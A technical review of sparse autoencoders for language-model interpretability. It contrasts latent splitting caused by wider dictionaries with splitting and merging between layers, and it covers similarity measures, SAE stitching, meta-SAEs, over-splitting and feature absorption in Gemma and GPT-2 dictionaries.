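# Feature splitting and merging between transformer layers, compared with splitting caused by dictionary width

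## Sparse autoencoders, layers and how latents are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on a language model's internal activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the word "panic", which is why researchers have trained so many SAEs to study how language models work.

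A latent for a broad concept can split into several narrower ones when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same layer of a model. The same pattern can appear between dictionaries of the same size trained on successive layers. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't change the model's activations, so a split within one layer must come from the dictionary. Between layers, the model does further computation, so the narrower latents may come from that computation, from the new dictionary, or from both. Researchers have to determine which before they can claim that the model refines a concept from one layer to the next.

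### The residual stream

A transformer language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer then has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, write the update at layer $i$ as

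$$r^{(i)} \approx r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output.

Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so information stays there until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading a direction and writing back its negative. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, notes that a single layer's contribution is typically a small fraction of the whole stream. Much of what is in the stream after layer 7 should therefore still be there after layer 8, and many latents in the two dictionaries should match.

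### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). The directions for those features then have to overlap, so reading along one of them also picks up some of the others.

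An SAE tries to recover the separate directions, on the assumption that only a few features are present on any one token. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, it takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, encodes it, and decodes it again:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoded vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Entry $i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on this token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is then a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation. Training lowers the loss

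$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the latents with nonzero activation. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra active latent. Other designs reach sparsity differently. Bricken and colleagues penalized the activations with an L1 term, which depends on their size as well as their number, while TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero.

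This loss has no term for concepts, the other layers, or what the model later does with $x$. If three latents for a concept give a lower loss than one, training favours three, whether or not the model treats the concept as three things.

For most purposes, two numbers describe a trained SAE: its width $M$, the number of latents in the dictionary, and its L0, the average number of latents active on a token. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and Gemma Scope's dictionaries for it range from 16,384 latents, or about seven per dimension, to about a million, or about 455 per dimension. Width and L0 vary separately, and Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different L0 for each combination of layer and width.

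The same authors use "latent" for the learned unit and keep "feature" for what the model itself represents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Earlier papers, including that of Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for the learned units as well. The distinction is essential for splitting because one feature may correspond to several latents, so features can't be counted by counting latents. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while dividing a single feature of the network among several latents.

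### What changes with width and what changes with depth

Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B can be compared across widths at one layer or across layers at one width. Layer 12 has residual-stream SAEs of seven widths, doubling from $2^{14}$ to $2^{20}$ latents, and each of the model's 26 layers has a residual-stream SAE with $2^{14}$ latents.

| | Same layer, different widths | Different layers |
|---|---|---|
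| Activation vector on a given token | Identical | Changed by the attention and MLP updates in between |
| Dictionary | Separately trained, with more latents | Separately trained, often with the same number of latents |
| Space of the decoder directions | The same | The same dimension, with alignment an assumption |
| Possible sources of a split | The dictionary | The model, the dictionary, or both |

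SAEs for two layers can differ because of how they were trained, even when their width and L0 are equal. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. On an MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model, the average decoder match between two such SAEs worsened as the number of latents grew and as more latents were active at once, though it improved with longer training. At least some of the difference between dictionaries for neighbouring layers will therefore be seed noise. This noise also affects comparisons of width, but there it can't be mistaken for a change in the model, because both dictionaries are trained on the same layer.

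SAEs with the same settings can also describe one layer better than another. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports SAEs for ten positions in a transformer that works on clinical event sequences rather than language. Each SAE had 3,072 latents, with 16 active per input. On one dataset, the share of activation variance that the SAEs reconstructed fell from almost 1.000 at the input to 0.848 at layer 6, then rose slightly to 0.860 at the end. If something similar holds in language models, and there is no obvious reason why it should not, a fixed width does not guarantee a fixed granularity, which is how finely a dictionary divides a given concept.

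### Measures of similarity

A researcher needs a rule for deciding which latents correspond before saying that one has split into several. The rules in use compare either the latents' decoder weights or the tokens where they fire.

Decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$:

$$c_{jk} = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\lVert d_j \rVert\,\lVert d_k \rVert}$$

Decoder cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it can be computed without running any text through the model. It is easy to interpret for two dictionaries on the same layer, because both sets of directions describe the same vectors. Between layers, the method assumes that the hidden states have an aligned structure, as Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) state in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. This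 is reasonable for neighbouring layers because of residual addition. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, considered decoder cosine but decided against it, partly because the organization of the residual stream might drift over several layers and partly because the measure ignores the data passing through the model. Their early results with it were not promising.

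Droste and colleagues measured how often causally linked latents have low decoder cosines. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layers 7 and 8 and on the output of layer 8's MLP, then searched for triples in which an earlier latent and an MLP latent together predict a later latent. To test a triple, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the later latent, counting a change of at least two of that latent's standard deviations as a strong effect. Of 38,125 triples with a strong effect, 88.0% had a decoder cosine below 0.7 both between the earlier and later latents and between the MLP latent and the later one. On Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the figure was 53.6%. Strong effects were more common when the MLP latent's cosine with the later latent was at least 0.7, occurring in 70.2% of those Pythia triples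 compared with 14.5% of all triples. These experiments test causation, and a latent need not point in the same direction as one it affects. Still, a low cosine is poor evidence that two latents in neighbouring layers are unrelated.

The other family of measures requires running text through the model and recording when each latent fires. Activation correlation is the Pearson correlation between two latents' activations over many tokens. The remaining measures treat each latent as simply on or off. Balcells and colleagues computed them for GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens, for every pair of latents in adjacent layers. Write $N_e$ for the number of tokens on which the earlier latent fires, $N_l$ for the later latent, and $N_{el}$ for tokens on which both fire. Then

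$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{N_{el}}{N_e + N_l - N_{el}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{N_{el}}{N_l}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{N_{el}}{N_e}$$

Necessity is how often the earlier latent fired when the later one did, and sufficiency is how often the later latent fired when the earlier one did.

In an invented example, a broad latent in one layer, the parent, fires on 1,000 tokens of a long text. A narrower latent in the next layer, the child, fires on 250 of those tokens and no others.

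| Measure | Value for parent and child |
|---|---|
| Necessity | 250 / 250 = 1 |
| Sufficiency | 250 / 1,000 = 0.25 |
| Jaccard similarity | 250 / 1,000 = 0.25 |
| Activation correlation, if each latent always fires at a constant strength | About 0.5 |
| Decoder cosine | Not fixed by the counts |

High necessity with low sufficiency is the pattern expected when a broad latent passes into a narrower one. Reversing the layers swaps the two values, as expected when a narrow latent passes into a broader one. Jaccard similarity and correlation are symmetric, so they cannot show the direction. However, none of these values depends on the parent and child belonging to different layers. Two dictionaries of different widths on one layer could produce the same counts as in the example.

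Necessity can also be misleadingly high. A latent that fires on 90% of all tokens will have a necessity of about 0.9 for any unrelated latent in the next layer. The counts also depend on the threshold for firing. Because the largest activation varies widely from latent to latent, Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. A child that responded weakly to the parent's other 750 tokens would therefore count as silent on them, and the split would look cleaner than it was. They also caution that a similarity based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious.

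The two families of measures can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove, for SAEs at the same location in a model, that two latents can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but identical firing patterns, even when reconstruction is perfect. The first case could arise from a split. In their idealized model of one, the children divide the parent's inputs and all keep its direction, so any two children have a decoder cosine of 1 but never fire together. The activation similarity between parent and child (correlation without subtracting the means) equals the square root of the child's share of the parent's squared activation. A child with a quarter share therefore has a similarity of 0.5, as in the invented example.

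That square root matters when researchers choose a threshold. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passed through to the next layer if some latent there correlates with it at 0.95 or more. For sparse latents the two versions of the correlation are nearly equal, so in the idealized model a child would need over 90% of the parent's squared activation to reach 0.95. An even split into four would register as one latent vanishing and four new ones appearing. Balcells and colleagues suggest that latents that vanish may have split or merged.

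The matching rule can also hide a split or a merge. Laptev and colleagues describe an earlier method that pairs the latents of two layers one to one, so it cannot represent either. Their own method matches each later latent to its nearest predecessor by decoder cosine. Several later latents can share a predecessor, so splits are visible, but each later latent has only one predecessor in the previous residual stream, so a merge of two latents there would appear as a single link. Matching between layers also depends on sparsity, and *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) reports that it becomes harder once more than about 100 latents are active.

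Researchers also use both families to compare dictionaries of different widths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses simulated data and matches latents across widths twice, once by decoder cosine similarity and once by Pearson correlation. It counts a latent as persistent only if it has a match in every larger dictionary.

### Unsettled vocabulary

"Feature splitting" normally means splitting caused by dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues introduced the phrase for SAEs on a one-layer model, where features could not split between layers. When they increased the dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents specific to base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) rose from one to three to many more. Lieberum and colleagues use the phrase in the same way when they call their SAEs of several widths at one site a "feature-splitting" suite.

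Work on changes between layers has no equally standard term. Balcells and colleagues write that some latents "specialize" in later layers, but say they have no theory of how this happens. Laptev and colleagues sort latents into "translated", "processed" and "newborn", and call the change in features from layer to layer "refinement". Bricken and colleagues had already used "refine" for what happens when the dictionary gets wider and the model stays the same. They also describe latents that merge, as well as latents that split, as the dictionary widens.

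Here, the observations are named separately from their causes. In width-wise splitting, several child latents in a wider dictionary replace one parent latent in a narrower dictionary on the same layer. In depth-wise splitting, several child latents in a later layer's dictionary match one parent in an earlier layer's dictionary. In depth-wise merging, one broader latent in the later dictionary matches several in the earlier one. Both depth-wise terms describe only the match, whatever its cause. One possible cause is refinement, in which the model's own layers make a distinction within a concept newly available or much stronger.

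## Splitting caused by a wider dictionary

Splitting caused by a wider dictionary is easier to analyse than splitting between layers, because both SAEs take the same activation vectors as input. A parent latent has split only if it is absent from the wider dictionary. Keeping the parent and adding narrower latents beside it gives the dictionary more detail but doesn't count as a split.

### Why training produces the split

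Take a concept with seven variants, such as the days of the week, and suppose a model represents it in the simplest possible way. Every token that names a day has the activation

$$x = p + c_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k, \qquad k = 7$$

where $p$ is a direction shared by all the days and $c_i$ is the direction for one particular day. Exactly one $c_i$ is always present. All the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Tokens that don't name a day lack $p$, so the SAE's constant term can't supply it. Three dictionaries could describe the day tokens:

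| Latents for the concept | Number of latents | Active per token | Summed activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent, along the average of the seven activations | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| A parent along $p$ and seven children along the $c_i$ | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven children along $p + c_i$ | 7 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If a dictionary has room for only one of these latents, the first row is the best option. Its squared error is $1 - 1/k$, because a single latent can't represent which day it is. The second row, with one latent for "day of the week" and one for each day, is probably what a person would write down. It reconstructs the activation exactly with two active latents, each with an activation of 1. The third row is also exact, but it uses a single active latent in the direction of $p + c_i$. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the latent's activation is only 1.41.

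If the loss adds $\lambda$ for each active latent, the three dictionaries have losses of $0.86 + \lambda$, $2\lambda$ and $\lambda$ per day token, so the third has the lowest loss for any positive $\lambda$. An L1 penalty depends on the summed activation instead, but it still favors the third dictionary over the second, because the sum is 1.41 for the third and 2 for the second. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the third dictionary uses one fewer of the $K$ places on each day token than the second, which leaves room for another latent. The encoder can easily select the right latent, because the presence of $c_i$ determines which one should fire.

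The parent latent exists while the dictionary is narrow and disappears once the dictionary is wide enough for the seven children. More width doesn't bring it back, since the third dictionary already uses one latent fewer than the second. Every day token still contains $p$ at full strength, and a linear classifier could still detect it. The parent latent's disappearance depends on a specific day always being present. If some tokens had $p$ alone, a latent for $p$ would still be useful on those tokens, and this leads to absorption.

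The same saving can produce a split even where the model has no hierarchy of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small SAE might learn six latents, two of which fire on any coloured shape. A larger one might learn nine latents, one per combination, so that only one fires. "Blue" would then appear to split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". "Square" would also appear to split, with "blue square" as a child of both "blue" and "square".

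Combinations like these take up latents that could have represented something new. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide SAEs learn frequent combinations of existing features in competition with features they have missed. A rough calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose two features that already have latents occur together on a fraction $f$ of tokens. A latent for the pair saves $\lambda f$, provided the encoder silences the two separate latents on those tokens. A missing feature that occurs on a fraction $g$ of tokens, with squared length $s$, would save $g(s - \lambda)$ if it got the latent instead. The combination wins when

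$$\lambda f > g\,(s - \lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, giving a latent to a pair that occurs on 1% of tokens reduces the loss more than giving it to a missing feature that occurs on 0.1% of them. How finely an SAE divides a common concept therefore depends on the penalty for each active latent, the text, and the dictionary's width.

### Splits in real dictionaries

The base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues are a well-documented case of this splitting. The single latent in their smallest dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string, and the three that replace it in the next size up together cover the same tokens. One fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that its strongest examples, unlike those for the other two, contained stretches that decode to readable ASCII text. One clue was a token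 that encodes six spaces in a row.

The distinction between letters and digits also matters for predicting the next token. The letter and digit latents promote largely the same tokens, but the digit latent promotes digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a token made of digits. The split reflects real structure, but tokenization determines whether a token consists of letters or digits before the model computes anything, so separate latents are not evidence that the model computed the difference.

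Another example does depend on context. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning text, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra and topology, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The token is the same in all these texts, so the model must have taken the subject from other tokens, and it did so before either dictionary read the activations. In a comparison of widths, this split therefore looks the same as the one between letters and digits, which didn't need context.

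Bricken and colleagues traced such families by linking latents with similar activations on the tokens where one of them fired. Merges made the resulting graph more complicated than a tree. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster less specifically. On that view, the children are closer to the model's own units than the parent is.

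Lieberum and colleagues matched the sparsity coefficients across six of their widths at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from about 16,000 to about 524,000 latents, and released a similar set of SAEs after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so comparisons that leave out the narrowest width avoid this difference in training.

Among the 9B SAEs, wider ones disturbed the model's predictions less at a given L0, and most of their latents fired more rarely. Splitting would make latents fire more rarely, but so would anything else that adds latents at a constant L0, because the average firing rate is L0 divided by width. At an L0 of 50, it falls from 0.31% of tokens in the narrowest SAE to 0.01% in the widest, whether the extra latents are fragments of old ones or represent rare concepts that the narrow SAE missed.

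### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to separate these two possibilities. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The basic step is to add the contribution of one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. The error falls if the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, whereas a rise in error means the combined SAE is probably representing the same information twice.

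Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers sort them by decoder cosine. They call a latent novel if its highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE is below a cut-off, and a reconstruction latent if it is above. From exploratory tests they set the cut-off at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

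| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

By these counts, 43% of the latents are novel, although the post's summary gives 35%. Adding all 657 of them reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on "make sure". The closest of the smaller SAE's 768 latents fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity is only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Widening a dictionary therefore adds new features as well as splitting existing ones. Retraining at the same size doesn't explain so many novel latents, since 94% of latents had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7 between SAEs of equal width.

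A novel latent can still be the child of a split, however. Return to the worked example, let $r$ be the length of the child's own part, so that the activation is $p + r\,c_i$, and suppose the smaller SAE has a latent for $p$ alone. Its squared error on this token is $r^2$. Adding the larger SAE's latent along $p + r\,c_i$ supplies the missing part but counts $p$ twice, so the error becomes 1. Adding the latent therefore helps exactly when $r > 1$. The cosine between the child latent and the parent is

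$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

which drops below 0.707 at the same point. This fits the cut-off for GPT-2 well, though Gemma Scope's lower one shows that real dictionaries are less tidy. It also means that the method sorts latents by how much of their direction is new. A day latent whose own part is twice as long as the shared part would have a cosine of 0.45 with the weekday parent and count as novel on GPT-2, even though it is one of the parent's children.

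The researchers swap reconstruction latents instead of adding them. They link latents of the two SAEs whose cosine similarity exceeds the cut-off, then replace each connected group from the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one. Individually, these swaps generally raised the error but almost always lowered L0, as expected from the worked example. When the researchers added the novel latents before making the swaps, both steps improved reconstruction on average. Novel latents raise L0 while swaps lower it, and the two effects roughly cancel in the trained GPT-2 SAEs. L0 stays between 42 and 44 from 3,072 latents upwards, while the reconstruction error keeps falling.

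In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask report a split much like the invented one. The 768-latent SAE has a weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent SAE has latents for individual days instead. The weekday latent's direction is close to the mean of the individual days' directions, as in the first row of the table. The fit isn't perfect, since they also found latents that cover several days.

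Leask and colleagues also found reconstruction latents with a high cosine similarity to several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would have to "blue" and "square" latents. Moving to a wider dictionary had combined directions as well as dividing them, as also happened in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Latents can therefore split and merge without any change in what the model represents.

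### Meta-SAEs and the search for canonical units

If larger SAEs learn combinations, it should be possible to take the combinations apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents active for each direction.

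A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E, among others. The components therefore include spelling as well as meaning. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included ones for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Those for a latent representing the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

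The researchers tested whether such decompositions were informative by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. These results are good evidence that many latents in a wide dictionary share components that a narrower dictionary represents separately.

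The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that the latents consist only of those components, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In the worked example, the shared direction $p$ makes up half the squared length of each child latent, and the other half is specific to that child. One might expect a figure near 55% if the Einstein latent combined general properties with something specific to Einstein. The unexplained part could also be noise, or structure that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to capture.

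Leask and colleagues use the two experiments to argue that SAEs don't find canonical units. A canonical set would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit in it could be broken into smaller ones). Stitching shows that smaller SAEs are incomplete, since adding novel latents improves them. The meta-SAE results suggest that larger SAEs aren't atomic. Widening an SAE makes it more complete but less atomic, so there seems to be no width at which a dictionary is both.

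This conclusion concerns SAEs, and the researchers say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They also acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend choosing a width to suit the task, and their tests support this. When they used a single latent to predict properties such as a review's sentiment or a text's language, the effect of width on accuracy varied between datasets. When they tried to remove one concept without damaging others, wider SAEs tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width.

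In Leask and colleagues' account, a narrow latent may be a compound of simpler ones, whereas Bricken and colleagues proposed that a broad latent blurs several true features together. In the worked example, a dictionary of $p$ and the $c_i$ reconstructs every day token perfectly, and so does a dictionary of the sums $p + c_i$, so reconstruction can't show which account is right. Training favors the second dictionary because it is sparser, and would do so whether the model's later layers use $p$ and $c_i$ separately or treat each sum as a unit.

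### Over-splitting

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a split whose children, unlike those in the earlier examples, had no evident meaning. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". One property that matters for the task is whether the correct name is the first or second of the two opening names. This property has only two values, so two latents ought to be enough.

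The researchers first built a dictionary by hand, averaging the activations of all sentences that shared a property. Each activation needed only three active entries, one for each of the two names and one for their order. In over 80% of cases, changing an entry to edit a property gave the same prediction as a real change of the activations. A compact description therefore existed and could be used to control the model.

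The SAEs trained on the same task divided the order property much more finely. In the query vector of one attention head, which helps determine which earlier tokens the head reads from, the SAEs typically had ten or more latents for it. Each fired on a small subset of sentences with the same order, and the subsets mostly didn't overlap. None had a clear interpretation. The SAEs divided the property this way even when the latents could have represented other properties of the sentences.

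When Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training data, the new latents for order resembled the old ones more than chance would predict. Something in the activations or the training objective was therefore influencing the split, so overfitting to the small training sets does not fully explain it. They also caution that the split does not necessarily mean the SAE failed, because the sparsest description of the activations may not include the two-valued property. They compare the SAE with a dictionary built by hand, not with a narrower SAE, so their result shows excessive splitting at a given width but does not trace how a parent latent splits as width increases.

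They then built a toy model in which they knew that there was nothing further to find. Each activation comes from one of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, chosen by a coin flip:

$$x = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}), \qquad \lVert \mu \rVert_2 = 2$$

The clouds are far enough apart that one can assign a point to the right cloud more than 95% of the time. Each cloud has no structure beyond Gaussian noise. The ideal SAE for a human reader has two latents, one along $\mu$ and one along $-\mu$, and an SAE with only two latents learns approximately this for a suitable range of sparsity penalties.

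The researchers compared the best two-latent SAE with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder directions at random from the data distribution, copied them to the decoder with their lengths set to 1, and gave every latent the same negative bias so that few would fire. For each sparsity penalty, they adjusted only the overall scale of the encoder. This random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent SAE at every penalty they tried, up to the point where the two-latent SAE hardly fired. Because the construction doesn't use a training sample, more data wouldn't reverse the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents on the same data, these also converged to solutions with many active latents.

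Random latents can reduce reconstruction error because most of each activation is noise. The average squared length of an activation is 104, of which 4 comes from $\mu$ and 100 from the noise. Two latents along $\pm\mu$ can reconstruct only one of the 100 dimensions, so they leave an average squared error of at least 99. With 1,000 latents, at least one often happens to point near a given activation and can remove some of the remaining error. Each latent then fires on its own small region of a cloud. Someone comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one would see two parents split into many children, although the boundaries between the children correspond to nothing in the data.

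Real activations aren't isotropic noise, and the toy model doesn't show how often such splits occur in language models. It does show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the child latents are meaningful. Researchers need other evidence of meaning, such as Bricken and colleagues' finding that their third base64 latent responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text.

If the children pick out a real distinction, that distinction was already present in the vector from which the narrow dictionary produced the parent, so the split can't show that any computation took place between parent and children. The distinction may have come from the token itself, as with letters and digits, or from the model's earlier computation, as with the subject of a mathematical text. A researcher has to look at activations from earlier in the model to find out which.

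## Absorption and hedging, two dictionary effects that resemble narrowing and merging

In the weekday example, the parent latent disappeared because every token that named a day named a particular one. Many broad concepts also cover tokens that have no specific latent. In a given dictionary, some words that start with S have their own latent but most don't, so a latent for "starts with S" is still useful for the rest. An SAE often keeps such a parent, but the parent stops firing wherever one of the more specific latents fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Narrow dictionaries tend towards a different fault, hedging, in which one latent mixes the directions of several correlated features. Neither fault requires any change in the model, but when two layers are compared, absorption can look like a concept that has narrowed, and hedging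 like two concepts that have merged.

### How the sparsity term produces absorption

Take two perpendicular feature directions of length 1. The parent $f_1$ stands for "starts with S" and the child $f_2$ for the word "short". The child never occurs without the parent, but the parent often occurs alone. In one of the toy models of Chanin and colleagues, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so the parent is alone on 20%. Two latents can describe these inputs in two ways:

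| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | Every input with $f_1$ | Inputs with $f_1$ but not $f_2$ |
| Parent's decoder direction | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent fires on | Inputs with $f_2$ | Inputs with $f_2$ |
| Child's decoder direction | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Active latents when both features are present | 2 | 1 |
| Average active latents per input | 0.30 | 0.25 |
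| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The gap arises because the parent's encoder direction changes from $f_1$ to $f_1 - f_2$, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$ on an input with both features. The child latent's decoder then adds the missing $f_1$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption reduces the total penalty by $\lambda$ on each input with both features, or by $0.05\lambda$ averaged over all inputs.

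Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers an L1 penalty, and that the penalty keeps falling as absorption increases. They give the parent's encoder the direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child's decoder the direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the summed activation on an input with both features is $2 - \delta$. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. If these must have length 1, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, as $\delta$ increases. Training can therefore move toward absorption gradually. A four-latent SAE trained on four independent features recovered all of them. When one feature depended on another, the latents for those two showed the absorbed pattern. The same pattern appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps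 the largest activations across a batch of inputs and has no L1 term.

Absorption can be partial. When the researchers let the parent feature vary in strength, the parent latent still fired weakly alongside the child, at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and stopped firing when the parent feature fell to 0.75. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. With a child feature that occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the parent was alone. A firing threshold like the one Balcells and colleagues use can make partial absorption look complete.

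### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, a concept with known right answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, using logistic regression, to detect that letter from the activations. They then picked the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

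No SAE's latents classified letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the chosen latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. At higher L0, they detected more words but also produced more false positives. The balance was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these averages, since the best value differs from letter to letter.

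One latent in a layer 3 dictionary, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, looks like a good detector of words that start with S. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

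To test whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers set each latent's activation to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect almost disappeared when they removed the probe direction from its decoder before zeroing it. The model was therefore still using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this information did not activate on that word.

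Chanin and colleagues use k-sparse probing to distinguish absorption from an ordinary split, such as the one they found at layer 0 between a latent for words with a lowercase "l" and another for words with a capital "L". A k-sparse probe is a classifier limited to $k$ latents, which a sparse regression selects beforehand. If raising $k$ by one improves the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. When $k$ went from one to two, the score rose by about 0.08 for "L" but hardly changed for "N". Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

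The absorption rate then counts what the split latents miss. The researchers take the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all $k$ latents are silent, and estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 in its effect on the score. Dividing by all the words that the probe gets right gives

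$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

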